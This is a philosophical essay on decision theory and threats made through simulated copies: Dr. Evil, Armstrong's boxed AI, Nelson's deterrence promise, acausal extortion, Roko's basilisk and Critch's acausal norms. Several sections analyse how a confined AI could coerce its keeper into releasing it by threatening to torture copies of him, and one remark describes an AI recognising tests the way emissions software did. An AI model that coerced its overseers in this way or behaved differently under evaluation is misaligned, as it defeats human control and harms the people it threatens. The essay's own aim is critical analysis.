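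Weatherson represents uncertainty with a range of probabilities. Dr. Evil's credence that he is Dup might run from 0.4 to 0.6, or even from 0 to 1. His credence that he is Dr. Evil would cover the same range, so he would treat the two possibilities alike without giving either a definite probability.

This also undermines step 3. Weatherson describes a gambler, Mack, who rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows about the die but nothing about the horses. Her credence that the die landed on two is one in six until she hears Mack celebrating a win. She then knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. Since she has no definite credence that horse two won, she no longer has one that the die landed on two. Similarly, Al's credence in heads may stop being a definite 10 per cent once he knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

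Weatherson's other main objection involves infinity. Dr. Evil makes infinitely many immortal duplicates of a woman called Morgan and wipes their memories every fifty years. One number on her body records which duplicate she is and another records how many wipes she has had, but she can't see either. If she learned that she was duplicate number 57, indifference would make her certain that she had had more than 57 wipes, because only 58 of the infinitely many possible numbers of wipes are 57 or lower. But if she learned that she had had 68 wipes, she would be equally certain that her duplicate number was at least 68. Weatherson considers this objection persuasive but not decisive, because some probability theorists already accept results of this kind. He also shows that the mere possibility of an endless series of duplications can cause similar problems.

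### How much doubt is enough?

Dr. Evil may have reason to surrender even if he thinks he is probably not Dup. Let x now be his credence that he is Dup, T how bad the torture would be for him, and L what he would lose by surrendering if he is Dr. Evil. If he cares only about himself and follows causal decision theory, surrender is better when

x × T > (1 − x) × L

If x is 0.5, the torture only has to be worse than losing the battlestation. If x is 0.1, it has to be more than nine times as bad as that loss, and if x is 0.01, more than 99 times. Someone who would give up a hundred battlestations to escape torture should therefore surrender even if he is 99 per cent sure that he is on the Moon.

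Much of Elga's practical conclusion holds despite the objections to his proof. If T is 1,000 times L and Dr. Evil's credence ranges from 0.01 to 0.6, surrender has the better expected result at every probability in that range. If his credence ranges from 0 to 1, surrender is better at some probabilities and refusal at others, so he needs a further rule. A cautious rule, which compares the worst expected result of each option, favours surrender whenever T is greater than L, while a more permissive rule allows either choice.

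Some philosophers would deny that Dr. Evil should have even a small doubt about whether he is Dup. On Timothy Williamson's view, a person's evidence consists of what he knows, so if Dr. Evil knows that he is on the Moon, his evidence rules out his being Dup. This may be the right account of evidence, but Dup would appeal to it with equal confidence, and the PDF would torture him for refusing to surrender.

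Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in exactly his state of mind, and arranging for the torture of any that surrendered. When he read the message, he would think he was probably one of those brains, so he would refuse to surrender. The PDF could have responded by creating thousands of brains that it would torture for refusing, Dr. Evil could have answered with millions, and so on. Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race".

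### The AI in the box

In 2010, Armstrong imagined an AI confined to a box that threatens simulated people unless its keeper, Dave, releases it. It can communicate with him only through a text terminal. It first threatens to make several million conscious copies of Dave and torture each for a thousand subjective years. If Dave doesn't care about copies, he can ignore this. The AI then says it will start every copy in the situation he was in five minutes ago, replay everything that has happened since, and torture only the copies that decide not to release it, and it asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

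Suppose the AI has made a million copies of Dave, and releasing it would kill all ten billion people on Earth, including him. Under Indifference, Dave is a million times as likely to be a copy as the original. If he counts everyone equally, copies included, he should release the AI only if torturing one copy is worse than 10,000 deaths. If he cares only about himself, refusing means almost certain torture and releasing the AI means a one-in-a-million chance of death, so he should release it if the torture is more than a millionth as bad as his own death. Self-interest therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of ten billion.

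These odds assume that the copies exist. Elga's principle doesn't cover how Dave should divide his credence between a world that contains copies and one that doesn't. Suppose that, before considering who he might be, he thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the AI has made a million copies. On one approach, he keeps that figure, and his credence that he is a copy is just under one in 1,000. On another, he weights each possible world by the number of people in his situation there, and his credence that he is a copy rises to 99.9 per cent. Philosophers disagree about which approach is right. The second exposes him to Pascal's mugger, since the AI can increase the pressure by claiming to have made more copies.

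Readers on LessWrong doubted that the AI could copy someone it knew only through a terminal. One compared this to compressing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. Others pointed out that a poor copy of Dave wouldn't know what the real Dave was like. But if the AI invents its captives' memories, Dave must also doubt what he remembers about computers, laboratories and the people he is protecting, and he loses much of his reason for believing that any AI could simulate him. Elga avoids this difficulty by assuming that the PDF can copy memories but can't make them up, so Dup's memories accurately record Dr. Evil's life.

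### How might Dave answer?

One reader argued that the AI was still waiting for Dave's reply, so it couldn't yet have made the copies it would make if he refused. But a copy reliving those five minutes would think the same, because, like O'Leary, it couldn't tell whether this was the first time. Another reader suggested that Dave demand that the AI torture him for one minute in a way that would be impossible through a text terminal, and promise to release it if it succeeds. Nothing would happen to the original, but an AI that wanted its copies to match him would leave them alone too, so Dave would learn very little from the test.

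Dave has a reason to say yes even if he cares only about himself, because he may be a copy, and the AI threatens to torture copies that refuse. Several readers said that he should refuse because the AI can't torture him if he is outside the box, and he can't release it if he is inside. This overlooks that a copy can avoid torture by saying yes, even though its answer doesn't release the AI.

Dave probably also cares about other people, so he may be willing to face torture to keep the AI from killing them. One reader suggested that if copies matter morally, they should also get a vote. If Dave would willingly suffer to save humanity, so would his copies, and torturing a million copies is less troubling if they agree to it. The AI would still inflict an immense amount of pain, and a copy might change its mind once the torture began.

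Another answer is for Dave to adopt a policy of always pressing the reset button. An AI that can predict him then gains nothing by threatening him. If the AI can't copy him accurately, he has less reason to think he is a copy. But if it can, it may have to threaten a conscious copy of him to find out how he will answer. If Dave is sure to refuse and is threatened by an AI that is almost never wrong, he should suspect that he is such a copy. By refusing, he helps to convince the AI that threatening the original would fail. It then gains nothing by torturing him, though he can't be sure that it won't. The AI could also try millions of other wordings on copies of him to find one that works, and a resolution to refuse this particular threat might not hold against all of them.

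The AI could also say that it had already run the copies and tortured those that refused. If Dave is the original, he can't help them, because their torture is over. But if he is a copy, his own torture may still be ahead of him, even though the computer finished it before the original read the message. Pressing the reset button therefore doesn't remove the threat to his own interests. Or the AI could commit to torturing the copies later, if it ever gets out by some other route. Resetting it might prevent this, unless other AIs with the same goals carried out the threat, though it is less clear why they would spend resources on punishing a man who had already refused.

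One reader imagined an AI threatening someone who is certain to press reset. The AI would simulate many people who resemble him in most ways but who would let it out. Because he is sure he will press reset, he can be fairly confident that he isn't one of them. The threat is then an appeal to altruism again, and the number of simulated people matters to him only if he cares about them.

### Torture whatever the copy answers

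Another participant changed the threat so that the simulated people's answers don't affect whether they are tortured. If Dave refuses, the AI will simulate millions of people facing the same choice and torture them all. The simulated people don't have to resemble Dave, so the AI doesn't need a scan of his brain.

A simulated person can't save himself by saying yes, because his fate is already settled. If Dave is the original, the AI can't torture him. The threat of torture therefore gives a causal decision theorist who cares only about himself no reason to say yes. But an evidential decision theorist may say yes. If Dave says no, he learns that the original refused, since he either is the original or exists only because the original refused. He is then almost certainly simulated. If he says yes, he may be the original, in which case the AI never creates any simulated people.

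The strength of this evidence depends on how Dave counts observers. Suppose the original is equally likely to say yes or no, and a refusal leads to a million simulated people, half of whom say yes. If Dave doesn't give extra weight to worlds with more people in his situation, he has about a one in three chance of being simulated if he says yes, and is almost certainly simulated if he says no. If he weights each world by the number of people in his situation, he is almost certainly simulated whatever he says, so the two answers are equally bad news. An evidential decision theorist who counts observers in this second way has no reason to give in to this version of the threat.

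### More copies on the other side

Dave could also try to outnumber the copies the AI punishes. One reader proposed that he commit to a plan. If he ever builds a superintelligent AI he can trust, he will have it use much of a galaxy to simulate him in exactly his present situation. Each copy that refuses to release the boxed AI will get a surprise party and then a blissful life. The boxed AI's computer, about a metre across, could never run as many copies.

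Let P be the number of copies that the boxed AI punishes for refusing, R the number that the later AI rewards for refusing, and b how good the reward is for each. T is again how bad the torture is. If both sets of copies exist, and we ignore the tiny chance that Dave is the original, refusing is better for him when

R × b > P × T

If P is a million and T is a million times b, R must be more than a trillion. The reader who proposed the plan conceded that it doesn't work for someone who gives far more weight to suffering than to happiness.

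The plan to reward copies also works less well if Dave may never build the second AI. Suppose the chance that he will is only one in ten. If he doesn't give crowded worlds extra weight, his chance of being a rewarded copy can't exceed one in ten, however many copies he plans to make, and his chance of being a punished copy stays at about nine in ten. If he does give them extra weight, a larger R helps him much more, but the same weighting also helps a threatener who increases P. This would lead to another brain race, and an AI that escaped somewhere else might have a galaxy of its own to use.

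### Deterring a hostile AI

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed using simulated copies to protect humanity from a hostile AI. Suppose such an AI wants only to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the Earth into computers, killing everyone as a side effect. Nelson suggested that people publicly promise in advance that, if they ever have a friendly AI, they will ask it to recreate the hostile one, with the same goals, beliefs and observations, and run it until it believes it is about to destroy humanity. They will let the copy finish its calculation if it spares humanity, and switch it off before it finishes if it doesn't. A real hostile AI that had read this promise couldn't be sure that it wasn't the simulated one.

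Let g be the AI's chance of finishing its calculation if it spares humanity, d its chance if it is real and destroys humanity, and s its credence that it is simulated. Sparing humanity is better for it when

g > (1 − s) × d

Suppose an AI has a 0.98 chance of achieving its goal if it spares humanity (g) and a 0.99 chance if it doesn't (d), provided it is not in a simulation. Giving in is then the better choice if the probability that it is in a simulation (s) is slightly more than 1 per cent. The threat works best on an AI with a limited goal, because sparing humanity leaves it nearly as likely to succeed. A paperclip maximiser may lose much more by sparing humanity, and it may not value simulated paperclips at all.

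Nelson, in *Things that could go wrong* (2007), describes this as a possible last line of defence with a small chance of success. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its designers, convinced that their own world was real, might program it to assume the same. It might have a goal of never being manipulated, or a goal that concerns only things outside any simulation. Michael Vassar added in a comment that humans might be unable to commit themselves to the promise, and that the AI might think it was in some other kind of simulation, where friendliness wouldn't be rewarded. Another correspondent suggested that the AI could use huge amounts of computing power to see whether its world could supply that much.

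Critics on LessWrong objected that a hostile AI might have any of countless goals, so a friendly AI would be unlikely to simulate the right one. This matters less if the friendly AI picks goals at random with the same frequencies as the accidents that produce real hostile AIs, because an unusual goal is then equally rare among simulated and real ones. Another critic thought that the AI would modify itself, before looking at the outside world, so that it couldn't understand such threats. Others answered that this wouldn't help it if humans switch off the simulated AI anyway. Another problem is that an AI might learn to recognise simulations, much as some car makers' engine software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

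Nelson also proposed a more general "open promise", which leaves the details to a future AI. People would commit to asking the AI which promise would have been most useful, and then keeping that one. The promise could use no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources, and it couldn't require anything they considered blatantly unethical, such as hurting simulated beings if their society forbade it. A later paper, *Message to Any Future AI*, takes up Nelson's idea and tells a future AI that it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence towards humans.

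Nelson's updated list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), adds that the AI may treat the promise as coercion and ignore it or retaliate, and that people may not keep the promise once the danger has passed. He also observes that people never change their behavior because of arguments that they might be simulated, and that other powerful minds may not either. In an earlier post on the same blog, he guessed that Elga himself would not surrender if he were in Dr. Evil's position.

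## Can extortion work when the two sides can never communicate?

Dr. Evil reads a letter, Dave reads a screen, and Fred has the aliens' videos. In acausal extortion, by contrast, no message from the threatener can ever reach the target, because he lives in another universe or will live only in the far future. He can only predict or simulate her, and she can only try to imagine him.

The idea of extortion without communication grew out of acausal trade. GreaterWrong's *Acausal Trade* describes this as a trade in which two agents each work out what the other would like and do it, so both end up better off, even though they may be unable to communicate. The model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, each player gets 10 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect. If only one defects, he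 gets 15 dollars and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

But suppose the other player is an exact copy who is sure to make the same move. Then either both get 10 dollars or both get 1 dollar. A causal decision theorist treats the copy's move as fixed, defects and gets 1 dollar. Evidential and policy-based theorists cooperate and get 10, though they never communicate with their copies. If cooperation can work without communication, perhaps a threat can too.

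### What such a threat needs

An ordinary threatener tells his target who he is, what he wants and what he will do. Here the target has to work all of this out for herself, so the threat needs several things that a letter would normally supply or make unnecessary:

- The target must work out that the threatener exists, what he demands and what he will do if she refuses.
- The threatener must predict her well enough to know whether the threat would change what she does.
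- He must want something that she can do where she is, even if he never sees it done.
- He must gain from punishing a refusal, or have bound himself to punish it, and she must be able to tell him apart from someone who would only let her believe in the punishment.

A threatener in another universe can't receive the target's money or move to her planet, so he has a motive to extort her only if he cares about what happens in a place that can never affect him. General Thud lacks that kind of concern. A threatener in our own future can have more ordinary motives, because what the target does now may change the world he lives in.

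Suppose the target gives each of the four conditions an independent chance of one in 100, so the chance that all of them hold is one in 100 million. If a trillion captives are threatened with torture as bad as death, the expected harm is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. That is far too little to justify the death camps, but it would justify handing over five dollars, if she knew whom to pay. So improbability alone doesn't give her reason to refuse small demands, just as it didn't with Pascal's mugger.

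### What each theory recommends

If the threatener is in another universe, nothing the target does affects the captives. Let w be the probability that he tortures them, H the harm this does and K what the target loses by yielding. For a causal decision theorist, refusing has an expected loss of w × H and yielding one of K + w × H. Refusing is better by K, however many captives there are. The only exception is a target who thinks she may be one of the threatener's simulations, since her answer might then affect what happens to her.

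A threatener in the future is different because the target's conduct can leave records that he will read. If she were certain that he would exist and would punish everyone who had refused, she could have reason to yield even under causal decision theory. But a threatener who also follows causal decision theory has no reason to punish a choice that is already in the past.

An evidential decision theorist yields when

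H × [Pr(torture | refuse) − Pr(torture | yield)] > K

Her choice need not cause the difference between the two probabilities. Her refusal may be a sign that a distant threatener, modelling people like her, foresaw a refusal and tortured the captives. If there are a trillion captives, torturing each is as bad as a death, and yielding would kill ten billion people, then a difference of slightly more than one percentage point is enough to favour yielding.

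The size of the difference depends on whom threateners choose. As before, let b be the chance that someone threatens her if she is a refuser, and e the chance that he carries out the threat. If threateners predict accurately and spare those who yield, she should yield when b × e × H > K. Suppose they threaten only people they expect to give in, and misjudge one refuser in 10,000. If they always carry out the threat (e = 1), the expected harm of refusing is 100 million deaths, so she should refuse. If instead there is a 5 per cent chance that a threatener threatens everyone, the expected harm is 50 billion deaths, and she should yield.

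A policy-based theorist asks whether threateners make such threats because of targets who yield. When threats arrived by letter, refusing was the better policy if b × e × H was less than a × K, where a is the chance that a yielding target receives a threat. She paid only when somebody threatened her. Here no letter ever comes, so a target whose rule is to satisfy threateners she can imagine pays whether or not they exist. Refusing is therefore better when

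b × e × H < K

This makes a great difference if such threats are rare. If a is one in a million and there are again a trillion captives, refusing is better with letters only if b is below one in 100 million. Without letters, b only has to be below one in 100.

Evidential and policy-based theorists thus face the same comparison before the target has any particular threatener in mind. Their reasoning diverges if she convinces herself that one has already made his threat, which puts her in the same position as the blackmail victim who has received the letter. By evidential reasoning, refusing would now be terrible news about the captives, so she yields. An updateless agent evaluates her rule as she would have before she was convinced, and still refuses if refusing was the best rule then.

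Policy-based theorists also disagree with each other. The LessWrong user Roko argued in 2010 that theories that let separated agents cooperate also let a later agent blackmail an earlier one. Yudkowsky replied that the obvious equilibrium is to accept all beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail, but he conceded that nobody had yet proved this formally. According to the Alignment Forum article, nobody has formally shown that agents who follow these theories would give in to blackmail either.

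One obstacle to a proof is that functional decision theory requires the agent to suppose something impossible, that a mathematical function gives a different output from the one it actually gives. Schwarz wonders why she doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses, which is at least possible. That would make the question clearer, but she would still have to know how a mind in another universe treats agents of that kind.

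### Roko's basilisk

Roko's basilisk is the best-known example of acausal extortion. Roko imagined a future AI that pursues what Yudkowsky called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they had made more moral progress. Such an AI would do so much good that it would want to exist as early as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. It would particularly target people who had thought of this argument, because they would be better able to simulate the AI. The argument is named after a legendary reptile that could kill with a glance, because merely hearing the argument was supposed to put people in danger.

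The Alignment Forum article explains the reasoning with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first and knows Bob's source code exactly. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If she is certain that he will exist, it seems she must pay him before he does. If Bob follows causal decision theory, she can see from his code that he won't bother to punish her. But if he follows updateless decision theory or Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, he may regard her accurate model of him as a copy of himself, whose conclusions match his own.

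Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, not that people should pay. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* quotes an exchange in which a commenter said that such threats would produce a mob with pitchforks rather than donations, and Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob. Many later accounts misrepresented his argument as an appeal for money.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. He later explained that he had never thought Roko's version was right, but had feared that some variant might be and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. Most of those who commented rejected the argument, but the ban made it famous, and outsiders took the ban as evidence that LessWrong's users believed in the basilisk.

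### Why punish someone who has already refused?

The most common objection to the basilisk is that once the AI exists, torturing people for their past choices uses up resources and achieves nothing. An AI that follows causal decision theory would therefore have no reason to carry out the threat. It might have reason to turn itself into an agent that keeps acausal bargains, but a LessWrong user called Tailcalled pointed out that this reason covers only bargains that start after the change, so it doesn't extend to punishing people for what they did before the AI existed.

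In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the fullest recent defence of the threat, Horosphere (2026) replies that this argument defines usefulness in purely causal terms. Newcomb's problem suggests that an agent can do better by treating its reasoning as also determining what others predicted. The reply shows that some threateners might not be causal decision theorists, but not that such threateners would gain by torturing anyone.

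Yudkowsky himself thought the common objection too quick, since the case for cooperating with one's copy is also a challenge to it. In 2014 he added one that applies to any threatener. A threatener would most like the target to believe that he will carry out the threat, and then not to spend anything on doing so. Let d be the increase in the chance that she yields that comes from his really being committed, rather than merely seeming to be. If G is what he gains when she yields and x is what the torture uses up, following through is worthwhile only when

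d × G > x

A reader of Raemon's *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) asked why an AI wouldn't torture people if that made them even slightly more likely to cooperate. If the AI would gain enormously from their cooperation and the torture used only a little electricity, a tiny increase in the chance of cooperation would indeed be enough to make it worthwhile. But if the target can't tell an AI that is committed to its threat from one that is pretending, she is equally frightened of both, so the commitment doesn't make her any more likely to cooperate.

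Writers disagree about whether a human could tell them apart. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to set themselves up for such blackmail even if they tried. Raemon similarly argues that vaguely imagining a future AI is very different from simulating one in enough detail to make a deal with it, and that such a simulation might take a brain the size of a planet. Horosphere replies that the target needs to understand only the part of the AI's mind that decides whether to punish her, and that a human can follow the argument for punishing.

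This reply assumes that the short argument determines what the AI does. The AI could work through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignore the result. Horosphere responds that if the AI could logically discard the conclusion, the human would have been mistaken to think it sound. But the human can't check whether the AI could logically discard it, because any reason for doing so may lie in the parts of the AI that she hasn't modelled.

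Horosphere also suggests that the AI could save resources by carrying out the torture in only a few randomly chosen universes. But if the AI tortures refusers in one universe in a million, the expected harm of refusing is also a million times smaller, unless the torture is a million times worse.

Ignorance may not protect a target that is itself an advanced AI. One commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what would happen once people built advanced AI. Two such systems might understand each other as well as Alice understands Bob. They would then have to rely on a policy of refusing, and nobody has proved that this policy is stable between them.

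### Which threatener, and which demand?

Some threateners might be easier to understand than a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In the LessWrong question *Is acausal extortion possible?*, the threatener is an alien who controls a superintelligence. The question assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every physically possible outcome happens on some branch of reality. On one branch, the alien uses his AI to simulate other branches, finds someone thinking about acausal extortion, and decides to torture copies of her unless she takes some action X.

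If many-worlds is right, such an alien certainly exists somewhere. A LessWrong moderator replied that people should weight what happens to their counterparts by the share of reality in which it happens, and that a tiny share isn't very relevant. The asker thought that enough simulations might make up for the small share. Another respondent argued that the alien couldn't observe our branch at all, because the traces branches leave on one another are too faint to decode within the physical limits of computation. The alien could still invent people and hope that some matched real ones, but he couldn't watch anyone and react to their thoughts.

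The more basic difficulty is that the target doesn't know what the extortionist wants her to do. One respondent to *Is acausal extortion possible?* asked how an alien could coerce her into doing what he wants if she has no idea what that is. The asker replied that the alien could want almost anything. One alien might want her to order chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla, because of some remote effect on the future, and another might want the opposite.

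Let u be the chance that someone tortures captives because she doesn't do X, and v the chance that someone tortures them because she does. Doing X is worthwhile only if

H × (u − v) > K

For ice cream, she has no reason to think that u is larger than v. She may not be certain that they are equal, which is the weakness of all arguments that opposite possibilities cancel out, but she doesn't know which would be larger if they differed. Her ignorance keeps her from concluding that she is safe, and also from knowing how to comply. But K is a definite loss, and she can't say that accepting it would help anyone.

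This didn't comfort the asker, since it seemed to mean she would be tortured whatever she did. That would be a fair complaint about the universe, but it isn't a reason to do X. Rivalry also weakens each threatener's motive. The respondent who asked about coercion had earlier imagined "mad gods" who copy people in other worlds, and had asked whether they would bother to copy someone who had realised that there were many such gods with opposite demands. No threatener can control a person who faces a thousand other conflicting demands, so each would spend resources on the torture and gain nothing. The asker answered that agents could divide their efforts among possible trading partners according to how likely each is to exist. That might work if the target had usable estimates, but here she has none.

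The basilisk's demand is less arbitrary than one about ice cream, because a future AI would probably prefer to exist. Horosphere uses this to distinguish the basilisk from Pascal's mugger, and adds that such an AI could appear on this planet within decades. This distinction is fair and may make u somewhat larger than v. However, "a future AI" covers many possible systems with different goals. A LessWrong user called Interstice pointed out that these systems would compete for influence over the same humans, and that each would have reason to punish people who gave in to the others. Targets can also make demands. One reader said he would build a paperclip maximiser to spite the AI unless it went far out of its way to please him.

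Horosphere doubts that rivalry would last, because agents who can extort one another without contact should also be able to cooperate without contact. They might agree to support a single demand, but the target would then have to know the terms of an agreement between minds that don't exist yet. If those minds can agree so easily, they could also agree to stop wasting resources on threats.

### What if some copy gives in?

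The person who asked whether acausal extortion is possible also worried that humans can't commit to refusing with complete certainty. If there are enormous numbers of copies of the target, some will give in, and the threatener may gain enough from those few to make the plan worthwhile.

This objection has some force, since a threatener who needs few resources can profit even if almost everyone refuses. But the copies who give in do so because of what they imagine, so they would give in just as often if he tortured nobody. Timid copies may therefore reward him for seeming dangerous, but not for carrying out the threat.

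The target also has no reason to give in just because some copies of her do. If her choice is linked to theirs, as policy-based theorists suppose, her refusal means fewer of them give in. If it isn't linked, her giving in doesn't change what the threatener gains from them.

### A norm against extortion

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about when cooperation without contact is possible, thinks people pay too much attention to frightening one-to-one bargains. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) argues that a civilisation would do better to work out what civilisations in general could agree on. Doing this by argument takes far less computing than simulating other civilisations that are simulating it in turn.

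He uses a result in logic called Payor's lemma to show that such reasoning need not go round for ever. Let x be the statement that two civilisations both leave each other's people alone. Suppose each follows the rule that it will do its part if it can prove that a proof of x would make x true. The agreement then follows in a few steps:

1. If x is true, then it is trivially true that a proof of x would make x true.
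2. So anyone who had a proof of x could turn it into a proof that a proof of x would make x true.
3. By the rule, both civilisations would then do their part. A proof of x would therefore make x true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof of that claim, so the rule applies and both civilisations do their part.

The lemma works for any x, including cruel ones, provided both sides adopt the matching rule. It shows that strangers can agree without simulating each other, but not what they would agree to. Critch argues separately that norms about respecting boundaries are likely to be widespread, because every living thing and every society depends on some boundary between itself and its surroundings. His examples range from asking before entering someone's home to asking a civilisation's consent before filling its surroundings with copies of oneself. He doesn't derive a ban on extortion, but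 he lists nonviolence among the values he expects acausal reasoning to favour, and he suggests that civilisations could refuse certain kinds of trade.

Yudkowsky gives a more direct reason to expect opposition to extortion. He argues that sane agents should oppose anyone who threatens to do whatever others most hate, because nobody wants to live in a reality full of such threats.

The decision theorist Wei Dai replied to Critch that our civilisation is probably typical and faces a high risk from AI. Most minds that take part in acausal agreements may therefore be AIs that other civilisations made by accident, and it is hard to guess what they would approve of. Critch had already said that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover or obey these norms. Another commenter asked why powerful civilisations would treat humans well when humans can offer them so little.

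Horosphere extends this worry, arguing that the norms might protect only minds that can help make them. Humans recognise that animals can suffer but leave them out when bargaining with each other, and a superintelligence might treat humans the same way. The comparison is disturbing, but it gives little support to the idea that acausal extortion would work. Farmers treat chickens badly but don't try to blackmail them, because a chicken can't work out what the farmer wants or what he will do if it refuses. A being that can't follow the reasoning behind the norms is unlikely to follow the reasoning behind a threat either. Horosphere says that both require only a simple understanding of other minds, which makes it harder to argue that humans are clever enough to be extorted but not to be protected by the norms.

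A norm might thus make acausal threats rarer. There is too little evidence for a target to rely on such a norm, but her reasons to refuse don't require it.

### Readers who cannot stop worrying

The argument has frightened some people badly. Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation Yudkowsky helped found, had terrible nightmares about an AI that punished people in this way. In 2023, Raemon wrote that about once a month LessWrong's moderators saw a new user worried about acausal extortion. One reader of the post had been thinking about the subject for about ten months. Horosphere wrote that they first dismissed the basilisk for reasons based on causal decision theory, but could not set it aside after learning about functional decision theory.

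Horosphere also takes it as a sign that the question is still open that LessWrong's users agree the basilisk doesn't work but don't agree on why. But this kind of threat works only if all of its conditions hold, so people can reject it for different reasons and all be right. Someone who doubts one objection can still rely on the others.

In Raemon's experience, further explanation rarely reassures people who are already anxious, because they soon think of a special case that nobody has addressed. The post recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends, and one or two conversations with a friend to understand the problem well enough to move on. It advises anyone who still can't stop thinking about it to see a therapist or psychiatrist, who can help without understanding acausal trade.
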